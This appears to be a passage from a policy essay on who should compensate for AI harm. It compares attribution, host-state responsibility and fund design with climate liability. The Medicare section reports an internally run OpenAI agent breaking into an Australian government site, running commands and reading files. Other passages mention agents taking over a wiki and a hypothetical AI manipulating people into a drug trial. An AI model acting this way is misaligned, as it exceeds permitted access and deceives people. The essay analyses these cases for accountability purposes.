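The choice of unit would also change the bills enormously. Suppose two developers have to divide $100 million of harm that investigators can't trace. A sells access to its models, while B lets anyone download its model for free. These figures are invented:

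| Unit | A pays, $ million | B pays, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 80 | 20 |
| Usage | unknown | unknown |
| Revenue | 99 | 1 |
| Dangerous capability | 55 | 45 |

Disputes over climate accounts usually change a country's bill by a few tens of per cent, whereas B's bill here varies 45-fold. The two developers could negotiate a mixture of units, but no experiment would show which mixture matched the harm they had done.

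Tracing harm requires a unit only when the harm builds up from many sources. When one system does damage at a particular time, investigators can look for that system directly.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

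OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare site, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted to activity involving the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

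As far as is known, Australians lost very little. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who revealed the breach on 24 September, described the site's contents as non-sensitive, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, though investigations were continuing.

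The main loss seems to be the cost of the response. Security agencies had to investigate, and the government has begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. Some of that money went toward fixing a weakness that Australia would have had to address anyway, much as banks would eventually have had to replace their encryption.

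#### Who accepted responsibility?

OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation, apologises, and promises to "take accountability" by helping Australia develop ways to detect and disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon also conceded that the company should have told government officials directly.

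Even so, at the end of September the government had not yet decided who was legally responsible, though it intended to pursue criminal charges if it could.

OpenAI does not appear to have paid any compensation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. According to The Queenslander, OpenAI will support government work with credits from an existing $1 billion fund, which it had so far used mainly in the United States. The credits may be useful, but they are more like a pledge to the climate fund than a settlement.

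#### Tracing that depends on the developer

In one respect the breach was far easier to trace than any climate damage, because it involved one agent, one company and a known hour, and connecting them did not require 10,000 simulations. But the evidence came from OpenAI, whose security team found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

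If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet, Australia might never have known it had a claim. The company was less forthcoming earlier in 2026, when a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Hugging Face's first announcement that it had been attacked did not identify OpenAI as the source.

Oil companies can't hide warming, though they have hidden plenty of what they knew about it, and outsiders can estimate their emissions from published production figures. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep the only record of what its agent did. Australia is expected to make companies report rogue agents. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the prime minister's department wrote after the breach, also deals with reporting obligations. A duty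 to keep records would matter just as much, because a company can't report information it has deleted.

#### The flaw in the website

OpenAI could point out that the agent got in only because the Medicare site had a flaw. Suppose the response cost $3 million. Australia would have spent nothing on it if either the agent or the flaw had been absent, so under the removal rule, OpenAI and Services Australia would each owe the full $3 million. As with the two emitters, the total owed, here $6 million, would exceed the damage.

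The harm required both the agent and the flaw, so arithmetic can't settle who should pay. We don't usually excuse a burglar from paying for half the damage because the owner left a window open. OpenAI did not intend a burglary, but it chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with a way to reach other people's computers. Services Australia had no say in that choice. The agency's flaw is a better reason to deduct the cost of fixing it from the compensation than to split the remaining costs.

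### When nobody has the records

Criminals who use a model on the developer's own servers leave traces there. Sophia (2026), in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, reports that OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to a dating scam that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The scammers had used the accounts to write promotional text and advertisements for a fake dating service.

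Knowing which model the scammers used does not show how much of the loss it caused. If they would cheat 300 men a month with ChatGPT and 240 without it, removing it from the calculation would attribute 60 men's losses to it. But nobody can observe how the scam would have gone without ChatGPT, or say which 60 men would have kept their money.

Investigators have much less evidence when a model is freely downloadable. Suppose thieves use one on their own computer to lock the files of a hospital in Peru, at a cost to the hospital of $10 million. The developer has no record of the attack. The hospital may recover the malicious code, but the code may not show which model generated it. Someone else may have removed the safeguards, and another person may have posted the altered version online. The developer, those two people and the thieves would all have contributed, and the hospital may be unable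 to name any of them.

Suppose an investigator identifies the model, but two other free models could have done the job equally well. Under the removal rule, each of the three developers owes nothing, because removing any one model would not have prevented the loss. Accepting the excuse that a rival would have built it anyway gives the same result. In the flawed website example, the same rule assigned more than the whole loss.

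Charging by share at least covers the loss, but someone has to set the shares. Download counts are an obvious but poor measure, because a student who downloads a model to write poems counts as much as a thief, and one download can lead to thousands of copies.

### Jobs that disappear abroad

Lost export jobs look more like climate damage, because they build up from many decisions. Suppose banks in London shift work from a call centre in Manila to AI over several years, and the centre's staff falls from 1,000 to 700. If employment in similar work that AI can't yet do fell by 10 per cent over the same period, economists could estimate that AI had eliminated about 200 of the centre's jobs and other causes the remaining 100.

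Like an estimate of how much income a hot year costs, this relies on an average, so it can't identify which 200 workers would still be there. It is also rougher, because exchange rates, a recession or a cheaper rival in another country may explain part of the difference, and economists have far fewer years of data on AI than on the weather.

Connecting the 200 jobs to a company is the hard part. A bank may buy its system from a software firm that sends each call to whichever of several models is cheapest that day. If any one developer had not existed, the other developers' models would have handled its calls, so a method that measures the developer's share of the harm by removing it would assign it almost none.

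Usage is a better measure of this harm than of harm from cyberattacks. Each call that a model answers replaces roughly the same amount of human work, so calls are closer than tasks in general to a uniform unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. A developer whose models handled 40 per cent of the calls could be linked to 80 of the 200 jobs. This calculation would require figures from the banks and software firms, which currently have no reason to publish them.

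### Easier and harder than carbon

Harm from an agent that breaks out of a developer's own tests is easier to trace than climate damage, if the developer keeps its records and discloses them. Harm from misuse of a model on the developer's servers can also be easier to link to a company, although how much the company contributed is often a guess.

Faulty medical AI falls somewhere in between. A hospital knows which product it bought, so the source is clear. But if the product misses 8 tumours in every 100 where the hospital's doctors would have missed 6, at least two of those eight patients lost an early diagnosis because of it, and nobody may be able to tell which ones. As with a flood that warming made more likely, a claimant can show an increased risk across a group more easily than the cause of one person's loss.

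Job losses from AI and attacks using downloaded models are harder to trace to their source than climate damage. Researchers can estimate a range for Chevron's contribution to climate damage, but an attack using a downloaded model may leave no evidence from which to estimate the developer's contribution. Total job losses can be measured, but they cannot be reliably divided among AI developers until companies publish their usage.

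The catastrophes that people fear most could be even harder to trace. If military AI systems from two rival states misinterpreted each other's actions and started a war, each state would hold half of the records and have strong reason to withhold them. Because the damage would come from the interaction between the systems, removing either one might have prevented all of it, and each state could truthfully say this about the other's system. Investigators would have no earlier wars of that kind from which to estimate an average, and the fighting might have destroyed the computers that stored the evidence.

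## Who would owe: AI companies or the countries that host them?

Even when investigators can trace an accident to one developer's system, the victims still have to decide who should compensate them. The developer caused the harm, but a government let it work on its territory and may have subsidised it or tested the model beforehand. Efforts to make polluters pay for climate damage have targeted both governments and companies. International courts have considered countries' responsibility, while a Peruvian farmer and two American states have sought money from companies. None of these efforts has produced a payment so far, but some of the obstacles would be smaller for AI.

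### The duty not to harm other countries

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The farmers had no practical way to sue the company in either country, so the American government took up their case. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to 1932, and a tribunal set up by the two governments later awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal laid down what lawyers call the no-harm rule: no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing".

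In the Trail Smelter case, a private company ran the smelter, but Canada was held responsible for the damage. The precedent is weaker than its fame suggests, because Canada had agreed to pay for the earlier damage before the tribunal met, and the source of the fumes was not in dispute.

The UN General Assembly later asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what states owe one another over the climate. The court's answer, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), extends the no-harm rule to greenhouse gases. The judges rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm across a border, not harm that builds up worldwide from many sources.

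The rule requires due diligence, which means a state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm abroad but need not guarantee that none occurs. A state that orders factories to fit filters and inspects them has probably met the standard even if a filter fails, but it probably hasn't if it never sends an inspector. The court expects more from states with more money and expertise, and it called the standard for the climate "stringent" because science has firmly established the danger.

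Several governments also argued that they were not responsible for the emissions of private companies. The court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. Emitting greenhouse gas is not unlawful in itself, but subsidising fossil fuels or granting licences to explore for them may count as such a failure.

A state that breaches its duty must stop and, if it has caused damage, make reparation, which can mean restoring what the victim lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. A state can breach the duty without causing damage, but an injured state that wants reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The court divided this into two questions. Attribution studies can often answer the first, whether climate change caused an event, but the claimant must still show how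 much of the damage is due to a particular state's breach. The court thought this harder than for local pollution but not impossible, and it would let an injured state pursue one wrongdoer without suing the others.

The judges declined to apply the polluter-pays principle. It does not appear in the climate treaties, and states have not accepted it as binding between them unless a treaty requires it. Governments that have adopted it have mostly done so by making private companies strictly liable for dangerous activities, whereas a state usually owes nothing unless it was at fault.

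### Must states now pay into the climate fund?

The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody, and the court did not accuse any particular state. But it was unanimous, and the judges presented it as a statement of existing law, so other courts are likely to take it seriously.

Martínez Blanco, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *What the ICJ Opinion Means for Loss and Damage Finance*, conclude that paying for loss and damage is now a legal requirement. They read the ICJ opinion alongside opinions from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On their reading, states must cooperate, prevent harm and repair the harm they wrongfully cause, and voluntary pledges are a poor way to meet those duties. Governments that leave the climate fund short of money may therefore be breaking the law.

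Contributors can defend a narrower reading. The International Court of Justice left states free to choose how they cooperate, as long as they act in good faith and with due diligence. A government could put its money into disaster insurance or a development bank and argue that it had cooperated. Reparation is also what a state owes when it breaks a duty and injures another state, whereas the climate fund pays without determining who broke a duty or caused the loss.

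For the fund, the narrower reading fits the opinion better because nothing in the court's reasoning turns a pledge into a debt of a specific amount. But the court also found that the climate treaties leave the ordinary law of state responsibility in place, including for loss and damage, so neither the treaties nor paragraph 51 of the Paris decision prevents a claim under that law. A state may do nothing wrong by declining to contribute to the fund, but it could still have to answer for its emissions policy even if it contributes generously.

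### A Peruvian farmer against a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya lives in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a lake that has swollen as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, for about €17,000. This was 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, and researchers had estimated that RWE was responsible for the same share of the world's industrial emissions.

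The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the Peruvian homeowner's claim against RWE in May 2025. Its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1 per cent, and thought any floodwater would be too shallow and slow to damage the building. But the judges largely agreed with him on the law. They accepted that German property law could make a large emitter pay its share of the cost of protecting someone's home, even on another continent and even before any flood. They also found that the permits for RWE's power stations did not oblige him to put up with the danger.

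The court did not need that principle to decide the case, and RWE disputes it, so other judges may not follow it. If they did, victims of AI could sue a developer in its home country, and the developer could not use a government licence as a defence. But Lliuya lost because he could not show a real danger to his own house, and victims of AI would face the same problem. A hospital in Huaraz would struggle to show that a particular model threatened its records, let alone calculate the developer's share of the threat.

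### Charging companies by law

A legislature can make companies pay without waiting for a lawsuit from someone whose house is threatened. Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in 2024, after severe floods the previous summer, and New York passed its own version later that year. Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026) traces the idea to a federal law that taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up toxic waste.

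| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies responsible for over 1 billion tons of emissions from extracting or refining fossil fuels | The same threshold |
| Years counted | 1995 to 2024 | 2000 to 2024 |
| Total to collect | What officials estimate these emissions cost Vermont | $75 billion over 25 years |
| Need to prove fault | No | No |
| Position in court | Awaiting a ruling in September 2026 | Blocked by two federal judges, under appeal |

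Both states count a company's emissions worldwide and divide the bill in proportion to them. New York's formula is:

payment = $75 billion × (company's emissions ÷ emissions of all the companies that must pay)

If those companies together had emitted 120 billion tons, one that had emitted 6 billion would owe 5 per cent of New York's $75 billion total, or $3.75 billion. Spread over 25 years, that is $150 million a year. Most of the money would pay for adaptation, such as better drains and flood defences. Because the total is fixed in advance, nobody has to connect a company with a particular storm.

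New York has not collected anything under its climate superfund law. The first payment notices were not due until 2028, and officials had only begun to work out who owed what when a coalition of 22 states and several industry groups won their case against the law on 31 August 2026. Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, report that the judge saw little difference between the law and an earlier lawsuit by New York City, which an appeals court had rejected. She held that federal air pollution law bars a state from charging companies for emissions outside its borders, and that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy.

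On 23 September, a second judge blocked the law on similar grounds, this time at the federal government's request. Jones (2026), in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*, points out that the ruling concerned who may assign liability for emissions, not whether emissions have cost New York anything. By late October, the state was appealing both decisions (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings*, 2026).

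Vermont, like New York, defends its law by arguing that it is raising money, not regulating emissions. The argument has some merit, since charging companies for what they emitted in 2005 can't reduce those emissions. But companies that expect more such charges may well emit less in future, which is one reason supporters like the laws.

The Supreme Court may settle the matter for every state. On 5 October it heard a case in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor to pay for climate damage. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described most of the justices as doubtful of Boulder's case, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described them as divided over what to write in their ruling. One justice has withdrawn, so a tie is possible, which would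 let Boulder's case go ahead in Colorado. Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, expects a decision as late as next spring and warns that it could end all such efforts by American states.

These obstacles are mostly American and mostly specific to air pollution. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that if somebody in California released a computer virus that did mass damage in Colorado, nobody would think that only federal law could provide a remedy. That comparison may help victims of AI more than it helps Boulder. But it could stop helping them if Congress passes the kind of law the White House wants, which Oweke says would govern AI federally instead of state by state.

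A foreign country such as Kenya could pass an AI superfund law without the US Congress's permission, but it would have trouble collecting from a developer with no assets there.

### How much control does a host country have?

The United States showed in 2026 that a government can recall a frontier model, which no government could do with every car and boiler on its territory. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, covers the main events. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's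 request.

Officials who can examine a model before release and take it off the market for nineteen days have much of the power that a licence would give them, even though the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. No official has comparable power over emissions, which come from too many sources for one person to switch off. A country that hosts a handful of frontier developers therefore has a weaker excuse than an emitting state for failing to prevent serious harm.

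A host country that tests AI models also learns what they can do. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, although nobody had proved that it laid them. The court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000. If officials tested a model, found that it could break into hospital networks and let the developer sell it abroad without safeguards, an injured country could make a similar argument against the host.

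The Albanian case also matters for AI because it did not involve pollution. The duty to prevent environmental harm grew out of the wider principle that the court applied there, so harm from AI doesn't have to resemble pollution for the principle to apply. States still disagree about how far it binds them when someone uses computers on their territory to attack another country, and the climate opinion does not resolve that disagreement.

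Proof would be difficult, since the host holds the test results. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a report by The Information, found that as of early November the government would not disclose how its framework operated. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the place where the direct evidence lay. A court could allow the victims of an AI accident to do the same.

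A government might decide never to test AI models, so that what it learns can't be used against it. The duty of due diligence partly removes this incentive, because it depends on what a state could reasonably do, not only on what it chose to do, and failing to regulate can be a breach. A rich host country that could test dangerous models but refuses should not owe less than one that tests them and makes an honest mistake. In practice, a claim against the country that refused would still be harder to prove, so some incentive not to test would remain.

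Control over releases also doesn't cover models that developers run internally. One week after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare site. OpenAI was running that agent internally, so a check before release would have come too late. To prevent a similar breach, the host country would need rules about what developers do inside their own companies.

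Subsidies are a weaker reason to hold a host responsible. A government that pays for a data centre helps the developer, but so does one that builds a road to it. A subsidy looks more like a breach when the government could easily have required safeguards in return but didn't.

### Reasons not to charge the host

Suppose a host tests every frontier model, inspects developers and punishes those that break the rules. One model still does $10 billion of damage abroad because of a flaw that no known test would have found. The host has met its duty, so it owes nothing. Victims can therefore recover less from a host that behaves well, which is a serious weakness for them in any claim against a state. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the full $10 billion.

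It is also unclear what precautions a host country should take. The International Court of Justice could set a strict standard for the climate because it had decades of agreed science to rely on. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the judges met privately with scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI has no body of findings with that authority, though UN members have given the UN a mandate to set up an independent scientific panel.

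A court also cannot simply copy what most governments do, because their approaches differ. Oweke contrasts Singapore's voluntary testing tools and India's non-binding guidelines with a Brazilian bill that would classify AI systems by risk. A host country accused of carelessness could probably point to a respectable country that does less. That defence will weaken as governments settle on common practices, and it is already unconvincing for obvious failures, such as ignoring a known break-in.

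A host country may also gain little from its developers. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company takes the profits. Britain gains salaries, taxes and some prestige. If Britain owed compensation for every accident involving a DeepMind model, it might pay far more than it had received. This is a fair objection to charging Britain as a beneficiary, but a poor one to charging it for negligence, because liability for negligence doesn't depend on how much the negligent party gained.

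Victims would also struggle to find a court to hear their claims. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it, so both of the main host countries could refuse to appear. A victim's own courts will usually decline to hear a case against a foreign government.

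The developer should owe compensation first, because it can be held liable even if it was not at fault, ordinary courts can hear the claim, and it knows the most about what went wrong. The host country should owe compensation second, if it failed to do what a capable government reasonably could.

### Built, run or used

Charging the host country also requires agreement on which country is the host. One company may train a model in California, run it in Finland and sell it to a clinic in Nairobi. Climate accounts can similarly assign emissions to the countries that burn the fuel or to those that consume the goods made with it. Vermont and New York instead assign responsibility to the companies that extract the fuel.

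In an invented example, a developer's models do $100 million of untraceable damage in a year. The developer trains all of its models in country A. It runs 30 per cent of their tasks on computers in A, 60 per cent in B, where electricity is cheap, and 10 per cent in C. Most of its users live in C.

| Basis for dividing the bill | A pays, $ million | B pays, $ million | C pays, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
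| Where the models are built | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Where they run | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Where people use them | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Charging for AI by place of use would often have the opposite effect to consumption accounting for the climate, though it seems the fairest way to copy it. Consumption accounting moves climate costs from exporters to wealthier importers, while charging by place of use would move AI costs from the rich countries that build models to everyone else, including poor countries whose governments had no say in their development. Some of C's $70 million would come from the people it was meant to compensate.

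Charging the country where a model runs matches liability to control better in one respect, since someone in B can shut down the computers. But B's government may not know which of a million tasks is dangerous. The developer can also move the work to another country within hours, and that country would then owe instead of B. If a thief downloads a model and runs it on a laptop in the victim's city, the victim's own country would owe.

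The country where a model is built is the best starting point for assigning responsibility for flaws in the model itself, because developers decide there how to train it and which safeguards to add. But this rule can point to the wrong country for a particular accident. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model and gives patients false advice. The local company is fairly clearly liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. If the local company ignored a warning that the model was unfit for medicine, its own government is the one that should have stopped it.

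Which country owes compensation could therefore depend on which decision caused the harm. Country A would owe it for weak safeguards and country C for a hospital's reckless use of the model, but in each case only if the country's government had failed in its duty. This takes more investigation than a single rule, but a single rule would regularly charge a country that could not have prevented the harm.

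States can also agree to share responsibility, as they have for satellites. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite, pays for the launch or provides the launch site must compensate people on the ground if the satellite falls on them, even if no one was careless. A victim can claim the whole sum from any of these countries, which then divide it among themselves. Countries that host AI have signed no similar treaty, but one would let the clinic in Nairobi claim compensation without having to argue over whether California or Finland was more responsible.

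### Who pays in the end

The party that receives the bill may not bear the cost. If a developer with 100 million subscribers had to pay $500 million a year, it could cover the cost by raising the price of each subscription by $5 a year. A doctor in Lagos who subscribes would then help pay compensation for harm to people like her own patients.

How much of a charge a developer can pass on to customers depends partly on how the charge works. A charge on each new task makes tasks more expensive to supply, so competitors that face the same charge will probably all raise their prices. A bill for past conduct, like New York's, doesn't change with future sales. A company that raised its prices to cover the bill would risk losing customers to rivals with smaller bills, so shareholders would probably bear more of it.

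It is sometimes acceptable for AI companies to pass the cost of compensation on to their customers. The OECD's 1972 polluter-pays rule was meant to work through prices, and a dangerous model should cost more than a safe one. But when the aim is to repair harm, passing on the cost is a problem because customers who did nothing wrong end up paying what the developer owes. Charging the host country has a similar result, since its money comes from taxpayers, unless the government later recovers it from the company.

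If host countries owed compensation, developers could also move to a small state that offered them light rules and low taxes, much as shipowners register ships in countries the ships never visit. That state would then owe enormous sums it could not pay. Frontier developers are harder to move than a ship's registration, because they need vast data centres and scarce staff, and the current host can restrict what they take with them. A charge based on where companies sell would give them little reason to move. A developer that left California for an island would still owe Kenya money for its Kenyan sales, and could avoid the charge only by giving up those customers.

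Charging both the company and the host country risks compensating the same loss twice. For example, New York City would be compensated twice if it won damages for a drain that the state's charge on an oil company had already paid for. Vermont and New York could each charge that company for their own drains without this problem, because the charges would cover different losses.

Capping victims' total recovery at their losses would prevent this while still letting them pursue several debtors. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm, the developer can pay only $6 billion, and the host country carelessly ignored a test that revealed the danger. The victims would collect $6 billion from the developer and $4 billion from the host, which could try to recover that money if the developer ever had funds again. If the host had been careful, it would owe nothing, and the victims would be left $4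 billion short.

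## How would a fund for AI harm have to differ from the climate fund?

A fund could pay the victims of an AI accident when the developer has gone bankrupt and the host country owes nothing. Victims now depend on lawsuits and companies' goodwill, and few receive anything. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found compensation in only 65 of them, or 6.13 per cent. AI companies paid in 53 of those cases. In one, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by its search suggestions.

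A copy of the climate fund would do little for these victims, because it would depend on voluntary pledges and a slow board. Most proposals for AI instead start from what companies owe.

### Who would pay whom

Weil wants developers to compensate the people they hurt and to pay punitive damages after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The court would award them damages for their injuries and add a sum for the much larger catastrophe that such a deceptive system might have caused. Nobody can collect that sum after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Weil would charge for the danger when a smaller accident reveals it.

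The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several developers had helped to build a model, a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. Hospitals and other businesses that only use the model would owe nothing under the bill, but could still be liable under other laws. Someone in Kenya might be able to sue under the bill, since it covers any model available in the state that passes it. But the bill creates no fund, so a bankrupt developer's victims would still go unpaid.

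Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the rest of the industry cover that gap. The idea comes from American insurance, where surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's policyholders. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of harm and the developer responsible can pay only $40 billion. Three other developers would divide the remaining $60 billion in proportion to the risk each one poses. If their shares of the risk were 50, 30 and 20 per cent, they would pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion.

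The proposal closest to climate policy is an "AI Superfund" modelled on Vermont's law. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposes charging developers part of what a state spends recovering from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Large employers that replaced workers quickly would help pay for retraining and family support. The money would go to the state, not directly to victims. Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than expected because a handful of companies dominate the market, but calls fair and accurate shares "a big if".

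These four proposals mainly concern American law. *Rethinking compensation in light of the development of AI* (Vellinga, 2024) explores a compensation fund because people injured by defective AI might go uncompensated even under the European Union's proposed liability reforms.

Tran looks at harm that crosses borders and finds the most detailed model in nuclear power. Under the 1960 Paris Convention, a reactor operator must have at least €700 million of insurance. The operator's country adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million. Victims claim through the operator and don't have to prove it was careless. The three minimums total €1.5 billion, which would cover little of the damage from a major AI accident. Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman uses for comparison, did about $125 billion of damage.

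AI also has no obvious equivalent of the reactor operator, a large company that controls one site. The business that deploys a model may be a start-up in a poor country. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem by charging developers, but it covers only those that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. It would not charge a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

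Tran is wary of asking governments to guarantee the payments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up schemes that compensated people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Governments had good reason to support these schemes because vaccination protects the public. AI developers mostly work for profit, and a public guarantee could make taxpayers cover the losses while developers keep the gains. Tran makes an exception where a government takes part in the risky work or profits from it directly. Tran treats climate policy mainly as a warning, because states have argued for decades about who is responsible for slow, diffuse harm.

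### Money for access

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Someone asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank there. She said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

No government or UN body appears to have proposed an international fund to compensate victims of AI. The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, proposed by UN secretary-general António Guterres, would help countries acquire the means to manage AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's final document similarly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared chips.

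Money for skills and chips could help a Barbadian bank use AI and check that it is safe, but it would not compensate the bank if an AI agent stole $50 million from it. Wider access may also lead to more accidents, because more people would rely on the systems. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer this kind of spending, since people who get free computing time may later become paying customers. A fund for AI harm should therefore keep separate accounts for this spending and for compensation. Otherwise, contributors could count training courses as compensation, much as rich countries count humanitarian aid as loss-and-damage finance.

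### Seven choices

| Choice | The climate fund | A possible fund for AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Voluntary pledges, mostly from governments | Compulsory charges on developers |
| Trigger for payment | The board approves a proposal | Losses pass a set threshold |
| Speed | The board decides at meetings a few times a year | An advance within days |
| Claimants | Vulnerable developing countries | Victims anywhere, starting with those who can't realistically sue |
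| Proof of cause | Harm "associated with" climate change | Modest proof to receive money, stronger proof to charge a developer |
| Board | 14 of 26 seats for developing countries | States write the rules and independent experts decide claims |
| Liability | Contributors deny it | Payment neither admits liability nor cancels a claim |

Compulsory contributions are more realistic for AI than for climate because there are few developers to charge. Oil importers already make such contributions under a 1992 treaty. A company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays a fee per tonne into a fund that compensates victims of tanker spills.

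Countries that buy AI also have some power to enforce a charge. Mottley wants the right to cut off a developer's models in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale", and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued at the same summit that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles before selling in a market. A government could also make joining a fund a condition of sale. Barbados alone is too small a market to insist on much, but a large group of countries might succeed, though even they couldn't stop people from downloading a free model.

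The Future of Life Institute's bill offers a starting point for the fund's trigger. It defines catastrophic harm as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths and injuries should be the same in every country, but a fixed dollar threshold for property damage disadvantages small ones. Barbados produces roughly $7 billion of goods and services a year, so $900 million of property damage would cost it about an eighth of its output and still not meet the threshold. A threshold of 1 per cent of national output would be about $70 million for Barbados and $300 billion for the United States.

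A hospital locked out of its records needs help within days. According to Climate Funds Update, the climate fund's board adopted a procedure in December 2024 for making decisions between meetings, under which a proposal passes if no member objects within 14 to 21 days. That is still slow for a hospital, and a single objection can block a proposal. A fund for AI harm could instead advance 10 per cent of a provisional estimate as soon as losses pass the threshold. Some of this money would go to claims that later turned out to be wrong, but the fund could recover part of it by reducing the final payment.

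The climate fund excludes rich countries, which makes sense for aid but not for compensation, because people in rich countries can be victims too. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026), OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in an American federal court, one of them brought by the government of British Columbia. The claimants accuse the company of failing to warn the police about a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in the province. A fund short of money should still help a clinic in Malawi before a Canadian province, because the province can hire American lawyers and the clinic probably can't. People should also be able to claim without their government's permission, since the government may have caused the harm by using a faulty system.

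The hardest choice is how much proof of cause to require. The fund might have to compensate victims of cybercrime worldwide if they had to show only that an attack was "associated with" AI, but requiring them to identify the model would leave most victims of attacks that used downloaded models with nothing. A fund could pay a victim who showed that AI had probably been involved, and demand stronger evidence before recovering the money from a particular developer. If that developer had deleted its records, the fund could presume that the records would have supported the claim.

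It may be impossible to show that AI was even probably involved in a particular attack. Suppose attacks on a country's hospitals rise from 400 to 500 a year and economists attribute the whole increase to AI. The fund could then pay every attacked hospital 20 per cent of its loss. This avoids deciding which attacks used AI, but a hospital whose attackers did use it would still recover only a fifth of its loss.

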